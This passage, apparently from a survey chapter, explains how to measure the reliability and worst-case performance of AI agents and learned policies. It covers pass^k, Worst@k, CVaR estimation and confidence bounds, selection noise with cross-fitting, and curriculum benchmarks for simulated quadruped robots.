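The choice of k can change the ranking of current models. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) has eight runs per task for eleven models, including these four:

| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

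Gemini 3.8 Flash is last of the eleven at k = 1 and joint third at k = 8. It completes a small set of tasks every time, while Kimi K3 completes a wider set unreliably. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks the agent never fails, so a large k rewards always completing a few tasks and gives almost no credit for completing the rest 80% of the time. A single value of k is as incomplete as a single α, and testers can avoid choosing one by publishing the whole curve.

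Claude Opus 5.5 has a pass@8 of 0.87 and a pass^8 of 0.44, so it solved 44% of the tasks every time, 43% sometimes and 13% never. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its average success rate of 0.69 would have given a pass^8 of only 0.05.

Thinkingbox is the largest of these tests. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 tasks from five kinds of business, such as retail and car insurance, and ran each task 20 times. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a fresh copy of the company's systems. It passes only if the final records are correct and it has changed nothing else.

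| Model | Mean success | pass^20 | Lowest domain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% (hotel and travel bookings) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 46.6% (car insurance) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 41.4% (bank IT support) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 45.7% (consulting support) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same mean but very different values of pass^20. Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20, so it would be a good choice if someone could check 20 attempts and keep the best. The pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because Li and colleagues raised each observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts adds 0.36 to the total instead of 0. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 is probably too large for this bias to explain.

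The last column gives each model's score in its worst domain. GPT-5.6-sol has the highest, at 57.5%, although its mean of 61.9% is below that of Claude Opus 5. The standard errors of these domain scores are about four points, so it is uncertain which of the two models does better in its worst domain.

Like mean task success, pass^k does not depend on how much damage a failure does. In about a tenth of failures, on average across models, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, which is probably worse for a customer than doing nothing.

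#### After reinforcement learning

Training can raise pass^k without making many more tasks solvable. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards from Thinkingbox. Mean success rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each domain, and the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 also rose. But pass@5 showed no clear difference and pass@20 hardly changed, so the trained model mostly became more consistent at tasks it could already do.

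The averages also hid some losses. The observed success rate rose for 291 tasks and fell for 126. Only 164 of these 417 changes were statistically significant, so many could be noise.

### Graded answers

Many tasks have partly correct answers. For these, Worst@k replaces success and failure with a graded score: the tester picks k runs of a case at random, takes the lowest score and averages over cases. With the n scores of one case sorted from s₁ (the lowest) to sₙ, the tester can compute the average over all choices of k runs exactly:

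Σ over i of sᵢ · C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

If every score is 0 or 1, the Worst@k estimate is the same as the pass^k estimate. For a case with nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.2, Worst@5 is 0.55, because half of all sets of five runs include the 0.2.

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios*, used Worst@k to test six models on dentistry. They chose 74 cases at random and ran each ten times. As k rose from 1 to 10, scores fell least on multiple-choice questions, more on open questions about clinical guidelines, and most in conversations with a simulated patient. The steeper fall in conversations suggests that long conversations produce more variable care. A fall alone would not show this, because Worst@k can never rise with k.

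A language model (GPT-4.1) graded the answers, and grading errors lower Worst@k more as k grows, because the minimum can come from an answer that was marked too harshly as well as from a bad one. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes MedGPT, which had the highest average score in the patient conversations. The other models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025.

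### Longer tasks

Repeated runs of a fixed set of tasks cannot show how an agent would perform on longer tasks. Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks in four lengths, from under five minutes to over two hours of human work. They ran ten open-weight models three times per task in each of two agent set-ups, for 23,392 episodes. They define a reliability curve as pass^k at each length, but their main results are average success rates and partial-credit scores.

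Mean success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The drop depended heavily on the type of work. Partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks, at 95%, and fourth on the longest, at 67%. A tester with only short tasks would have picked the wrong model for long ones, whatever k they used.

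Khanal and colleagues also found that the variance of success rates more than doubled on longer tasks for the four strongest models, and they interpret this as a sign of capability. Most of the increase follows from the drop in average success. A result scored 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so a fall from 94% to 83% multiplies the variance by about 2.5, close to the 2.6 measured for the model with those averages.

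### Reworded requests and failing tools

Real users also phrase requests in different ways, and real tools sometimes fail. A tester can treat each combination of task, wording and fault setting as a separate scenario. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) does this by varying the number of repetitions k, the perturbation level for the wording and the fault level for the tools. Lighter perturbations swap synonyms, date formats and the order of instructions. Heavier ones add irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. Faults include timeouts, incomplete data and refusals because the agent has made too many requests.

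The main test used 20 tasks, three perturbation levels, two fault levels and two agent designs, with two runs of each combination. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% for the original wording to 88.1% under heavier perturbations, and to 84% when tools also failed. A simple agent that alternates reasoning and action did slightly better than one that also reviews its own failures.

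In a separate comparison of fault types, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts and 75 of 80 with request limits. A difference of four runs is weak evidence that request limits are harder to handle. Both models in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old, and k = 2 is too small to show much about consistency.

These conditions form a scenario grid, but its weights are not yet meaningful. At Gupta's higher fault level, 17.5% of tool calls fail, and timeouts and request limits each make up a quarter of the faults. Gupta cites no usage data for these proportions. An average over the grid therefore depends on how many mild and severe settings the designer included, and the α in its CVaR would not correspond to a fraction of real use.

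A company that runs an agent could set better weights from its own records, using tool logs to measure how often calls time out and past conversations to see how customers phrase their requests. CVaR over the grid becomes informative with such weights. If the data aren't available, it is safer to publish the result for each setting as well as the worst one.

The worst setting needs checking before anyone relies on it. A careless paraphrase can change what a request means, so that the agent fails because it followed the new wording. Some faults on Gupta's list, such as a suspended account, may, like the frictionless floor, make the task impossible.

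The grid could also vary the customer's personality. Agarwal and colleagues simulated customers with different temperaments, and on one task the success rate was 50% with some temperaments and 100% with others. That experiment had only 19 conversations, and the share of real customers with each temperament is unknown.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* handles the problem by scoring 15 agents' consistency over repeated runs separately from their robustness to faults and reworded prompts. Readers can then weight the scores themselves, although the tracker's overall reliability score still has to combine them in some way.

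## Estimating tail scores from a finite test

Policies A, B and C had exact scores on all ten scenarios. A real test samples some scenarios from a larger space and runs a few episodes in each, so its tail score is an estimate. The estimate can be wrong because few scenarios fall in the tail, because the sample misses the scenarios where the policy fails, or because some scenarios look worst by chance.

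### Ten scenarios out of a thousand

In a test with 1,000 random scenarios, CVaR at α = 0.01 is the average of just ten scores. Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, give a formula for its standard error in large samples. (CTE, or conditional tail expectation, is an insurance term for CVaR.) For n independent scenarios with exactly measured scores,

standard error ≈ √{ [V + (1 − α)(q − CVaR)²] / (αn) },

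where V is the variance of the scores inside the tail and q is the quantile. The divisor αn is the number of scenarios in the tail. The term with q appears because the test also has to estimate where the tail begins.

Suppose a policy's scenario scores follow a bell curve with mean 80 and standard deviation 10. With 1,000 scenarios, the formula gives:

| Score | True value | Standard error | Scenarios needed to match the mean's standard error |
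|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 0.32 | 1,000 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 62.5 | 0.61 | 3,700 |
| CVaR at 0.01 | 53.3 | 1.45 | 21,000 |

The errors are much larger for a policy that usually succeeds but sometimes fails completely. If a policy scores 100 in 99.5% of scenarios and 0 in the rest, its CVaR at 0.01 is 50, and the estimate has a standard error of 22. The test produces five failures on average, but it could easily produce three, which gives an estimate of 70, or seven, which gives 30.

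In *Summary of “Variance of the CTE Estimator”* (2008), Manistre and Hancock warn that no set of formulas works in all circumstances and recommend checking the approximation for each application. One obvious problem occurs when a test happens to produce no failures, because every score is then 100 and the estimated standard error is 0.

Another approach is to fit a smooth curve to the lowest scores and extrapolate. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) explains why it is hard to choose where the fitted tail should start. An extreme cutoff leaves few scores to fit, while a milder one adds bias because the curve no longer matches the real tail. The method also assumes that the unseen part of the tail continues the visible part. That seems a poor assumption for a robot that walks well on nearly every floor and falls over on a few.

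### Bounds that need the worst possible return

A confidence bound is more cautious than a standard error. It gives a value that the true CVaR exceeds with, say, 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. The tester must know the lowest possible return L, because otherwise a disaster too rare to appear in the test could lower CVaR by any amount.

Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, derive such a bound from the lowest result in the sample. If the number of independent draws N satisfies

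N ≥ log(1 − γ) / log(1 − ε),

then with confidence γ, at most a fraction ε of all outcomes lie below the lowest one observed. In the least favourable case, that whole fraction scores L. Converted from costs to returns, the bound for ε smaller than α is

CVaR ≥ (1 − ε/α) × lowest observed return + (ε/α) × L.

Akella and colleagues tried this on three simulated robots that had to reach their goals without coming too close to each other. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.02 and 95% confidence, they needed 149 runs. The bound was 80% of the lowest observed result plus 20% of the worst possible one. It held in all 50 repetitions of the procedure when checked against a CVaR computed from 20,000 runs.

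The method assumes that the draws are independent and come from the distribution the tester cares about. A regular grid violates this assumption, as do random draws from a simulator whose conditions differ from those in real use.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, use the whole sample instead of its lowest value. With 95% confidence, the true share of outcomes below any given score exceeds the observed share by at most

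e = √(ln 20 / 2n).

The bound therefore moves a fraction e of the sample from the top to L and computes CVaR on the result. With 1,000 draws, e is 0.039. At α = 0.01, the moved fraction fills the entire tail, so the bound is just L, and improving on that takes about 15,000 draws. In most of their experiments, this bound was tighter than an earlier one by Brown from 2007. (The paper misprints one definition of CVaR, which Thomas (2020) corrects in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*.)

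For the bell-curve policy, with returns that cannot fall below 0, the true CVaR at 0.1 is 62.5. Typical 95% bounds are:

| Draws | Bound from the lowest return | Bound from the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 36 | 60 |

With more data, the whole-sample bound approaches the true value, while the other bound gets worse because the lowest return keeps falling. The tester should choose between them before seeing the results, since picking the better of two 95% bounds afterwards gives less than 95% confidence.

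This kind of guarantee needs more episodes when α is small. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) gives a certificate for plans made with incomplete information. Its margin on the cautious side is proportional to 1/α and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so halving α requires four times as many episodes to keep the same margin.

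### Failures the test never meets

Suppose a policy fails in 0.1% of the scenario space. The chance that 1,000 random draws all miss the failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Finding it with 95% probability takes about 3,000 draws. As a rough rule, if N random draws produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the policy fails in at most 3/N of the space.

If the policy scores 0 in the failure region and 100 everywhere else, a test that misses the region overestimates CVaR at 0.1 by 1 point, CVaR at 0.01 by 10 points, and the worst-case score by 100 points.

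A regular grid is a poor way to search a large space. With five values per parameter, it needs 625 scenarios for four parameters and 390,625 for eight. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) instead tests four-legged robots on 2,048 randomly drawn terrains, described by eight parameters such as slope, stair height and gap width. If a policy fails in 0.1% of such a space, there is a 13% chance that none of the 2,048 terrains will fall in that region.

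The 3,000 random draws are enough to detect a failure of that size, however many parameters there are. They also include thousands of different values of each parameter, while the grid includes only five. If a robot falls only in a narrow range of friction between two grid values, none of the grid's 390,625 scenarios will show the failure.

A grid does better than random sampling when failures occur in the corners of the space, because it can include the extreme values directly. Suppose a robot falls only when four parameters are all in their worst tenth. That region covers 0.01% of the space, so random sampling needs about 30,000 draws to find a failure, but a single grid scenario with all four at their extremes is enough.

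#### Why larger tests have lower minima

Adding scenarios to a test can lower its minimum but never raise it. For the bell-curve policy, the average results of tests of different sizes are:

| Random scenarios | Lowest score | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| 1,000 | 47.6 | 62.5 |
| 10,000 | 41.5 | 62.5 |

The policy is the same in every row. Someone who compared its minimum over 10,000 scenarios with another policy's minimum over 100 could easily pick the worse policy. The CVaR estimate stabilizes as the test grows because more scenarios fall in the tail. In very small tests it is slightly too high on average, since ten scenarios rarely include any from the far end of the tail.

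The simplest remedy is to run all policies on the same scenarios. If one policy was already tested on more scenarios than another, the tester can estimate its average minimum score over random subsets the size of the smaller test. The Worst@k formula gives this estimate when scenarios replace repeated runs.

### When luck picks the worst scenarios

So far we have treated each scenario score as exact. With only a few episodes per scenario, some scenarios score badly because the policy was unlucky there, and a tail score selects those scenarios. Gilewicz and colleagues call this effect selection noise.

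Their example has 2,000 terrains, and the robot's true success rate is 0.5 on every one. The true CVaR at 0.25 is therefore also 0.5. The tester runs four episodes on each terrain. By chance, the robot fails all four on 1/16 of the terrains and succeeds exactly once on another 1/4. The worst quarter of the results consists of all the terrains with no successes, which make up 6.25% of the total, and enough terrains with one success to supply the other 18.75%. The estimated CVaR is

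(0.0625 × 0 + 0.1875 × 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.19.

A tester could conclude that the robot has serious trouble on a quarter of the terrains, even though all the terrains are equally hard. More episodes reduce the bias only slowly. With 100 episodes per terrain, the estimate is still about 0.44. The minimum is even more misleading, because with four episodes per terrain, about 125 of the 2,000 terrains have no successes, giving a worst-case score of 0.

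#### Cross-fitting

The remedy is to rank the scenarios on one set of episodes and score them on another. Gilewicz and colleagues adapted their tail score from the evaluation of Rutherford and colleagues, and they compute it like this:

1. Run every scenario in two independent passes, with four episodes in each pass.
2. Rank the scenarios by their results in the first pass and select the worst quarter.
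3. Average the second-pass results of the selected scenarios.
4. Swap the two passes and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Average the two answers.

In the simulation, this gives 0.49, close to the true 0.5. Bad luck in the first pass still affects which terrains the procedure selects, but it doesn't affect how the robot does there in the second pass. Using only four episodes produces many ties, and breaking them at random keeps the list order from affecting the result.

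Cross-fitting has the opposite bias, overestimating CVaR, when scenarios really differ in difficulty. Suppose the true success rate is 0.5 on a quarter of the terrains and 0.9 on the rest, so the true CVaR at 0.25 is again 0.5. After four episodes per terrain, about 28% of the terrains in the apparent worst quarter are easy ones where the robot was unlucky. They raise the cross-fitted estimate to 0.61, whereas ranking and scoring on the same episodes gives 0.44.

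The true CVaR lies between the two estimates in this example, and for any fixed set of scenarios it lies between their averages over repeated tests. The true CVaR is the lowest true mean score of any quarter of the scenarios. Cross-fitting estimates the mean of a quarter that may not be the worst one, so on average it gives at least the true CVaR. Ranking and scoring on the same episodes favors scenarios that scored low by chance, so on average it gives at most the true CVaR. Both estimates use the same data, so a tester can report both without running more episodes. A wide gap between them indicates too few episodes per scenario.

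The benchmark's results show the upward error. For one robot trained with domain randomisation, the cross-fitted CVaR was 84.6%, slightly above the mean success rate of 84.5%, although a true CVaR cannot exceed the mean. Either the terrains were about equally hard for this robot, or four episodes were too few to identify the hard ones.

#### A guarantee for every scenario at once

The tester can bound the worst-case score on a fixed grid from below by computing a lower confidence limit for each scenario and taking the lowest. This works only if all the limits hold simultaneously. *CORE-RL* (2026), a reliability test for learned policies, makes this point about certifying a policy for a range of operating conditions. It uses 10,000 rollouts for each combination of policy and condition.

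With that many rollouts, making the limits hold simultaneously widens the margin only a little. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, puts the 95% lower limit for a single success rate 1.2 percentage points below the observed rate. To cover 100 conditions at once, the tester allows each limit a 0.05% chance of error instead of 5%, which increases the margin to 1.9 points. With only four rollouts per condition, the margin for 100 conditions would be 97 points, too wide for the guarantee to be useful.

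### A small test for many policies

Running every new policy on thousands of scenarios may be too slow, especially if the tests involve people. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm called RPOSST that picks a few test cases to represent a large pool. It starts from the results of some existing policies, called tuning policies, on the whole pool. The designer also supplies several possible weightings of the pool, since they may not yet know which cases will matter most.

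The most practical version repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. Propose weights for every possible set of m test cases.
2. For each pair of a tuning policy and a pool weighting, measure the gap between the small test's score and the full test's weighted average.
3. Average the gaps over the worst pairs, for example the worst 1%.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this average.

It then returns the set and weights from the round with the lowest average gap. Step 3 is a CVaR of the test's errors rather than the policy's returns. Focusing on the worst errors makes the small test more reliable for future policies that are hard to assess.

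With enough rounds, the resulting test comes as close as the designer likes to the best possible test with m cases. The guarantee assumes the table of results is exact. It extends to new policies only if their results are mixtures of the tuning policies' results, so varied tuning policies are important.

Morrill and colleagues tried this on the racing game Gran Turismo 7 with 46 opponents, 43 of them learned policies and three built into the game. In each of 100 random splits, they used 80% of the policies for tuning and the rest to check the test's accuracy. When choosing two opponents, RPOSST picked the same pair 90% of the time. One wins about half its races, so it helps distinguish stronger policies from weaker ones. The other is weaker, which helps identify the worst policies, and the best policies beat it almost every time. Results against these two opponents gave the same top three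 policies as results against all 46.

The poker results were more mixed. On data from a 2017 competition with 15 programs, RPOSST had much lower errors than the next best method on the hardest pairs to assess, because it could weight the chosen cases unequally. On data from a 2012 competition with 12 programs, it only matched the best of the simpler methods. In a version of the racing test that penalised collisions, errors were larger and similar across all the methods.

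A test like this finds strong candidates quickly but estimates tail scores poorly, because it approximates a weighted average and its two cases cannot reveal a failure in a third. If every tuning policy handles slippery floors, RPOSST can leave them out of the test, and a later policy like A would then score 100 despite failing on them. The finalists still need to be run on the full set of scenarios to get their tail scores.

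### Choosing a policy on limited data

Selecting the policy with the best estimated score adds another error. If 20 policies all have the same true CVaR and each estimate has an independent standard error of 1.45 points, the highest estimate will be about 2.7 points too high on average. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse, and testers can correct for it by scoring the selected policy again on new scenarios.

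Fresh scenarios do not remove a different cost, which Besbes and Rieger (2026) analyse in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*. They consider an organisation that repeats the whole process many times, each time collecting new data, choosing an action and then using it. The outcome depends on luck in the data as well as luck in use. They take CVaR over both and split its shortfall from the best possible value into two parts:

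- the average loss in CVaR from choosing actions that are worse than the best one
- the sample-risk premium, an extra loss that arises because different data lead to different choices.

The premium can be positive even if every choice is optimal. Translated into returns, their example has α = 0.5 and two actions. The safe action always returns 1. The gamble returns 2 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR is also 1. The organisation tries the gamble once, then takes the safe action if the gamble returned 0 and repeats the gamble if it returned 2. Over many repetitions, the final return is 2 in 9/16 of cases, 1 in 4/16 and 0 in 3/16. The worst half averages 0.75, so the premium is 0.25.

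The same effect made the pooled CVaR of episodes lower than the average of separate CVaRs, except that here data sets take the place of scenarios. The worst half of all cases comes largely from the gambles that went wrong. With mean-return scoring, the premium is always zero, because the average of the separate means is the overall mean.

In Besbes and Rieger's numerical examples, the premium accounts for about 74% to 97% of the total shortfall. Those examples involve choosing a single number, such as how much stock to order, and nobody has yet shown that the premium is as large for learned policies. The premium matters most to a company that retrains and redeploys often, while a customer who receives one finished policy faces only that policy's own CVaR.

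### What to report with a tail score

Two testers can get very different tail scores for the same policy, so a reader needs to know how each tester got the number. A useful report states:

- the level α, and whether the tail is over scenarios, single episodes or steps
- how the tester chose and weighted the scenarios, how many there were, and how many fell in the tail
- the number of episodes per scenario, and whether the same episodes both ranked and scored the scenarios
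- a standard error or confidence bound, with the method and any assumed lowest return
- for random draws, the size of failure region that the test could easily have missed
- how many policies the tester compared, and whether the winner's score comes from fresh scenarios.

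## What tail scores show about brittleness and stability

A policy is brittle if its return collapses under small or plausible changes of scenario, as Policy A's does on the slippery floor. A policy that scored 10 on every floor would also have a low CVaR, but it would be weak everywhere rather than brittle. Brittleness shows up as a large gap between the mean and the tail score.

Researchers call policies and training methods "stable" in three senses, and each needs its own test:

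- A policy is stable across scenarios if it does about equally well in all of them. The minimum and the CVaR of the scenario scores test this.
- A policy is stable across episodes if it gets similar returns each time it runs in the same scenario. CVaR of the returns within a scenario tests this, as does pass^k.
- Training is stable if repeated runs of the algorithm produce similarly good policies, and if performance does not drop sharply during a run. The tester needs several training runs, or regular checks during one run, and can then take CVaR over the runs or over the drops.

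A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. If policy B averages 80 in every scenario but fails in one episode out of five, it is stable across scenarios but not across episodes. If only one training run in five produces a policy as good as B, training is also unstable, which testing B alone cannot show.

### Equal means, different tails

The clearest case of a tail score finding something the mean misses comes from Rutherford and colleagues. They compared curricula, which are rules for choosing the scenarios an agent trains on. In their main task, a simulated wheeled robot must cross a map 11 metres square without hitting anything. Its laser scanner reaches 6 metres, so it rarely senses the whole map. They compared domain randomisation with three other kinds of curriculum:

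- Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) stores the random levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly.
- ACCEL also stores high-regret levels, and makes small random changes to them to create new ones.
- Sampling For Learnability (SFL), their own method, tries the current policy on thousands of random levels and trains on those it solves some of the time. If the policy solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half.

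Rutherford and colleagues ran each trained policy ten times on each of 10,000 random, solvable levels. They selected the α per cent of levels with the lowest success rates, ran the policy on those levels again and reported its success rate in the new runs, which serve the same purpose as cross-fitting. They repeated the test for ten training runs of each method and averaged the results.

At α = 100%, where CVaR is the mean, all the methods looked alike. They separated as α fell, and SFL did best over a wide range of levels. The differences barely showed in the mean because every method solved the vast majority of maps. If two policies differ only in the worst 1% of levels, where one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 20%, their means differ by 0.4 percentage points and their CVaRs at α = 1% differ by 40 points.

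The same thing happened in Minigrid, a standard maze task. Most methods did about equally well on a set of hand-designed mazes, but SFL did clearly better on the worst random ones. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of walls, the methods performed very similarly even in the tail. A tail score can distinguish policies only if the test contains levels hard enough for some of them to fail.

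### Why the regret methods had weak tails

Training on high-regret levels is supposed to protect an agent's worst case, so the poor tail scores of PLR and ACCEL are surprising. Rutherford and colleagues blame the way regret is estimated. One common estimate subtracts the return the agent predicts on a level from the best return it has had there. Another averages the amounts by which results beat the agent's predictions. Both are inaccurate when the agent predicts poorly, which is likely for a robot that senses only part of the map.

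The direct evidence that these estimates track success rate is fairly weak. Across 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates, the first estimate rose only slightly with success rate, and the second was only weakly related to learnability, with a lot of scatter.

The levels that PLR and ACCEL stored are better evidence. They show that both methods spent most of their training on levels from which agents had little left to learn. Agents already solved PLR's stored levels about 85% of the time and ACCEL's about 95% of the time. The stored levels had an average learnability of 0.01 to 0.02, no better than the 0.01 for the random levels that SFL sampled. The levels that SFL selected averaged 0.22.

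In one experiment, agents matched SFL in the tail when their training levels were chosen by a close approximation of true regret. For this task, that approximation is the agent's failure rate, with only solvable levels allowed. The method requires knowing in advance which levels are solvable, and it did poorly without that knowledge. SFL doesn't require it, but its score applies only to tasks that end in success or failure in a deterministic environment.

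### Comparing policies level by level

CVaR scores each policy on its own worst levels, which may differ between policies. It therefore cannot show whether one policy is better on every level or whether two policies fail on different levels.

Rutherford and colleagues use a heat map to compare two methods level by level. One method's success rate is on the horizontal axis, the other's is on the vertical axis, and the colour of each cell shows how many levels it holds. Levels that both methods solve are at the top right, and levels that only the first method solves are at the bottom right. With SFL on the horizontal axis, many levels were in the top right corner for each method it was compared with, and there were generally more levels below the diagonal, where SFL does better, than above it.

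Counting the scenarios on each side of the diagonal shows how often one policy beats the other, but not by how much. Policy A beats policy B in 90% of scenarios, but that figure is misleading without the size of A's one loss.

For each pair of curricula in their benchmark of four-legged robots, Gilewicz and colleagues report the share of levels on which each does better, the average difference in success rate, and the average absolute difference. Chance alone makes the absolute difference positive. They estimate each success rate from 40 episodes, so two identical policies that solve a level half the time would differ by about 9 percentage points on average. They calculate this chance difference for every pair and use it as a reference.

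The reference is probably too low for comparing curricula, because the 40 episodes come from five training runs and the runs differ. In the extreme case, each run produces a policy that either always or never solves a given level, with equal probability. The solve rates on that level for two sets of five runs from the same curriculum would then differ by about 25 points on average.

### Fourteen curricula on five robots

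The quadruped benchmark is the largest test so far of whether mean and tail scores disagree. Gilewicz and colleagues trained each of five simulated robots five times with each of fourteen curricula, for a total of 350 training runs. An episode succeeds if the robot never falls and ends at least a set distance from its starting point. The main test uses 2,048 random terrains at difficulty 0.25, where every slope, step and gap is a quarter of its full size.

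At this difficulty, CVaR at α = 0.25 hardly changes the order of the curricula:

- On the Go2 robot, all fourteen are in the same order by mean and by CVaR.
- On Go1, the first eleven places are the same.
- On Barkour, third and fourth place swap.
- On W01-TEK, second to sixth place change order, but these five curricula are within about a point of each other on both scores.
- On Spot, the curriculum with the best mean (17.9%) has a CVaR of 11.8%, below the 12.5% of ACCEL, whose mean is 17.4%.

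Gilewicz and colleagues conclude that, except on Spot, the curricula that solve more terrains do not do so at the expense of the hardest ones. This is plausible, but the test could easily have missed a disagreement between mean and CVaR scores. The worst quarter is a mild tail, and cross-fitting ranks each terrain on only four episodes, so many easy terrains end up in it. On W01-TEK, every curriculum's CVaR is within 1.5 points of its mean.

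The two scores disagree more at full difficulty. These are some of the results for W01-TEK:

| Curriculum | Mean success | CVaR at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain-CL | 43.5% | 24.6% |
| ACCEL-SFL | 40.5% | 23.6% |
| SFL | 40.3% | 18.3% |
| ACCEL | 39.5% | 19.9% |

Terrain-CL, a method from robotics practice, raises the difficulty when at least half of a group of robots succeed and lowers it when they make little progress. It has the highest mean and the highest CVaR. SFL (here in a simplified version) and ACCEL-SFL both choose levels by learnability, but ACCEL-SFL starts from easy terrains and gradually changes them. Their means are almost equal, but ACCEL-SFL's CVaR is 5.3 points higher, much more than the variation between training runs would explain.

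### A good tail on the wrong terrain

The benchmark also includes held-out terrains absent from every training curriculum, such as regular stairs, trenches and waves. On Go1, Terrain-CL solved 62.3% of the random terrains at difficulty 0.25, and an easy version of domain randomisation solved 61.6%. On the held-out terrains, the gap between them grew to 7.2 points, with Terrain-CL solving 45.8% and domain randomisation 38.6%.

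The tail score did not predict this gap. On the random terrains, the two curricula had CVaRs of 60.9% and 60.4%, as close as their means. On Barkour, SFL ranked ninth of fourteen on the random terrains by both mean and CVaR, but first on the held-out terrains.

The random terrains included nothing like the held-out stairs. At difficulty 0.25, the tallest upward step is 1.25 cm for a robot of standard size, while the lowest step in the held-out stairs is 2 cm. Even the worst random terrains therefore have no real stairs, however small α is.

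Harder random terrains gave some warning. On Go1, Terrain-CL already solved 19.1% of full-difficulty terrains, while the easy version of domain randomisation solved 13.2%. For this pair, widening the range of scenarios was more informative than looking further into the tail. But harder terrains would not have picked out SFL on Barkour, where SFL solved 3.1% of full-difficulty terrains and Terrain-CL solved 5.0%.

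### The same policy, run again

In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully study stability across episodes, which they call policy reproducibility. They imagine two robots with the same mean return. One cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, while the other cooks a slightly worse breakfast every day. Most people would prefer the second robot.

They measure the spread of a policy's returns by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of a return from the median return. To compare policies, they subtract a multiple of the spread from the mean:

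score = mean return − λ × MAD

The user chooses the weight λ. (The paper calls this weight α, but it has nothing to do with the level of a CVaR.)

Flageat and colleagues did ten training runs per algorithm and ran each trained policy 256 times. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot starts from slightly different positions. SAC, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, had an average return of 7,269, and a form of evolutionary search had 5,306. At λ = 2,000 the ranking reversed, with SAC scoring 3,646 and the evolutionary search 4,627.

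That reversal depends on an extreme weight. The MAD was only 1.7 points for SAC and 0.3 for evolutionary search, so SAC's returns typically varied by a couple of points in seven thousand. Few users would give up almost 2,000 points to remove that variation. The case for evolutionary search is stronger when the robot's actions are noisy, because the MADs are then 119 and 0.9, and a weight of about 20 is enough to reverse the ranking.

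The MAD also fails on the breakfast robot. If the superb breakfasts all have the same return, that return is the median and 85% of mornings match it exactly, so the MAD is 0, as if the robot were perfectly consistent. The interquartile range, which Flageat and colleagues suggest as an alternative, is also 0. They chose the MAD because a few outliers barely affect it, but here the outliers are the failures that matter. CVaR at α = 0.15 would be the return of a burnt breakfast.

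A robot's behaviour can also vary without changing its return, and no score computed from returns would detect this. For example, a robot might fetch the ingredients by a different route each morning and finish equally well, but the unpredictability could be dangerous for a person sharing the kitchen. Flageat and colleagues measure this variation by comparing descriptions of the behaviour itself, such as how long each foot touches the ground.

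### Training runs and drops during training

Gilewicz and colleagues report that one version of PAIRED had an average success rate of 70.3% across five training runs on the W01-TEK robot, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points. In a rough-ground test with a 10 cm limit, the same five runs coped with 8.0 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5 cm. Those rough-ground results are only possible if four runs reached the limit and one scored zero. The success rates are consistent with four runs near 82% and one near 23%.

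Gilewicz and colleagues put a curriculum in the top group if it is not significantly worse than the best one. The failed run made the results for this version of PAIRED so variable that it qualified with an average of 70.3%, while the easy version of domain randomisation, at a steady 90.2%, did not.

Taking CVaR over training runs makes such failures visible. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan et al., 2019) proposes metrics that apply CVaR across runs and to drops in performance during training. With five runs, CVaR at 0.2 is the score of the worst run, so a useful estimate takes many more runs than most researchers can do.

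A drop can mean a fall from the previous check or from the best level so far, and the two can differ. If a policy loses 2 points at each of 20 checks, no single drop is larger than 2, but the policy ends 40 points below its peak. Wu and colleagues used the average drop to show that UACER trains more steadily, but an average can also hide one large collapse among many small changes.

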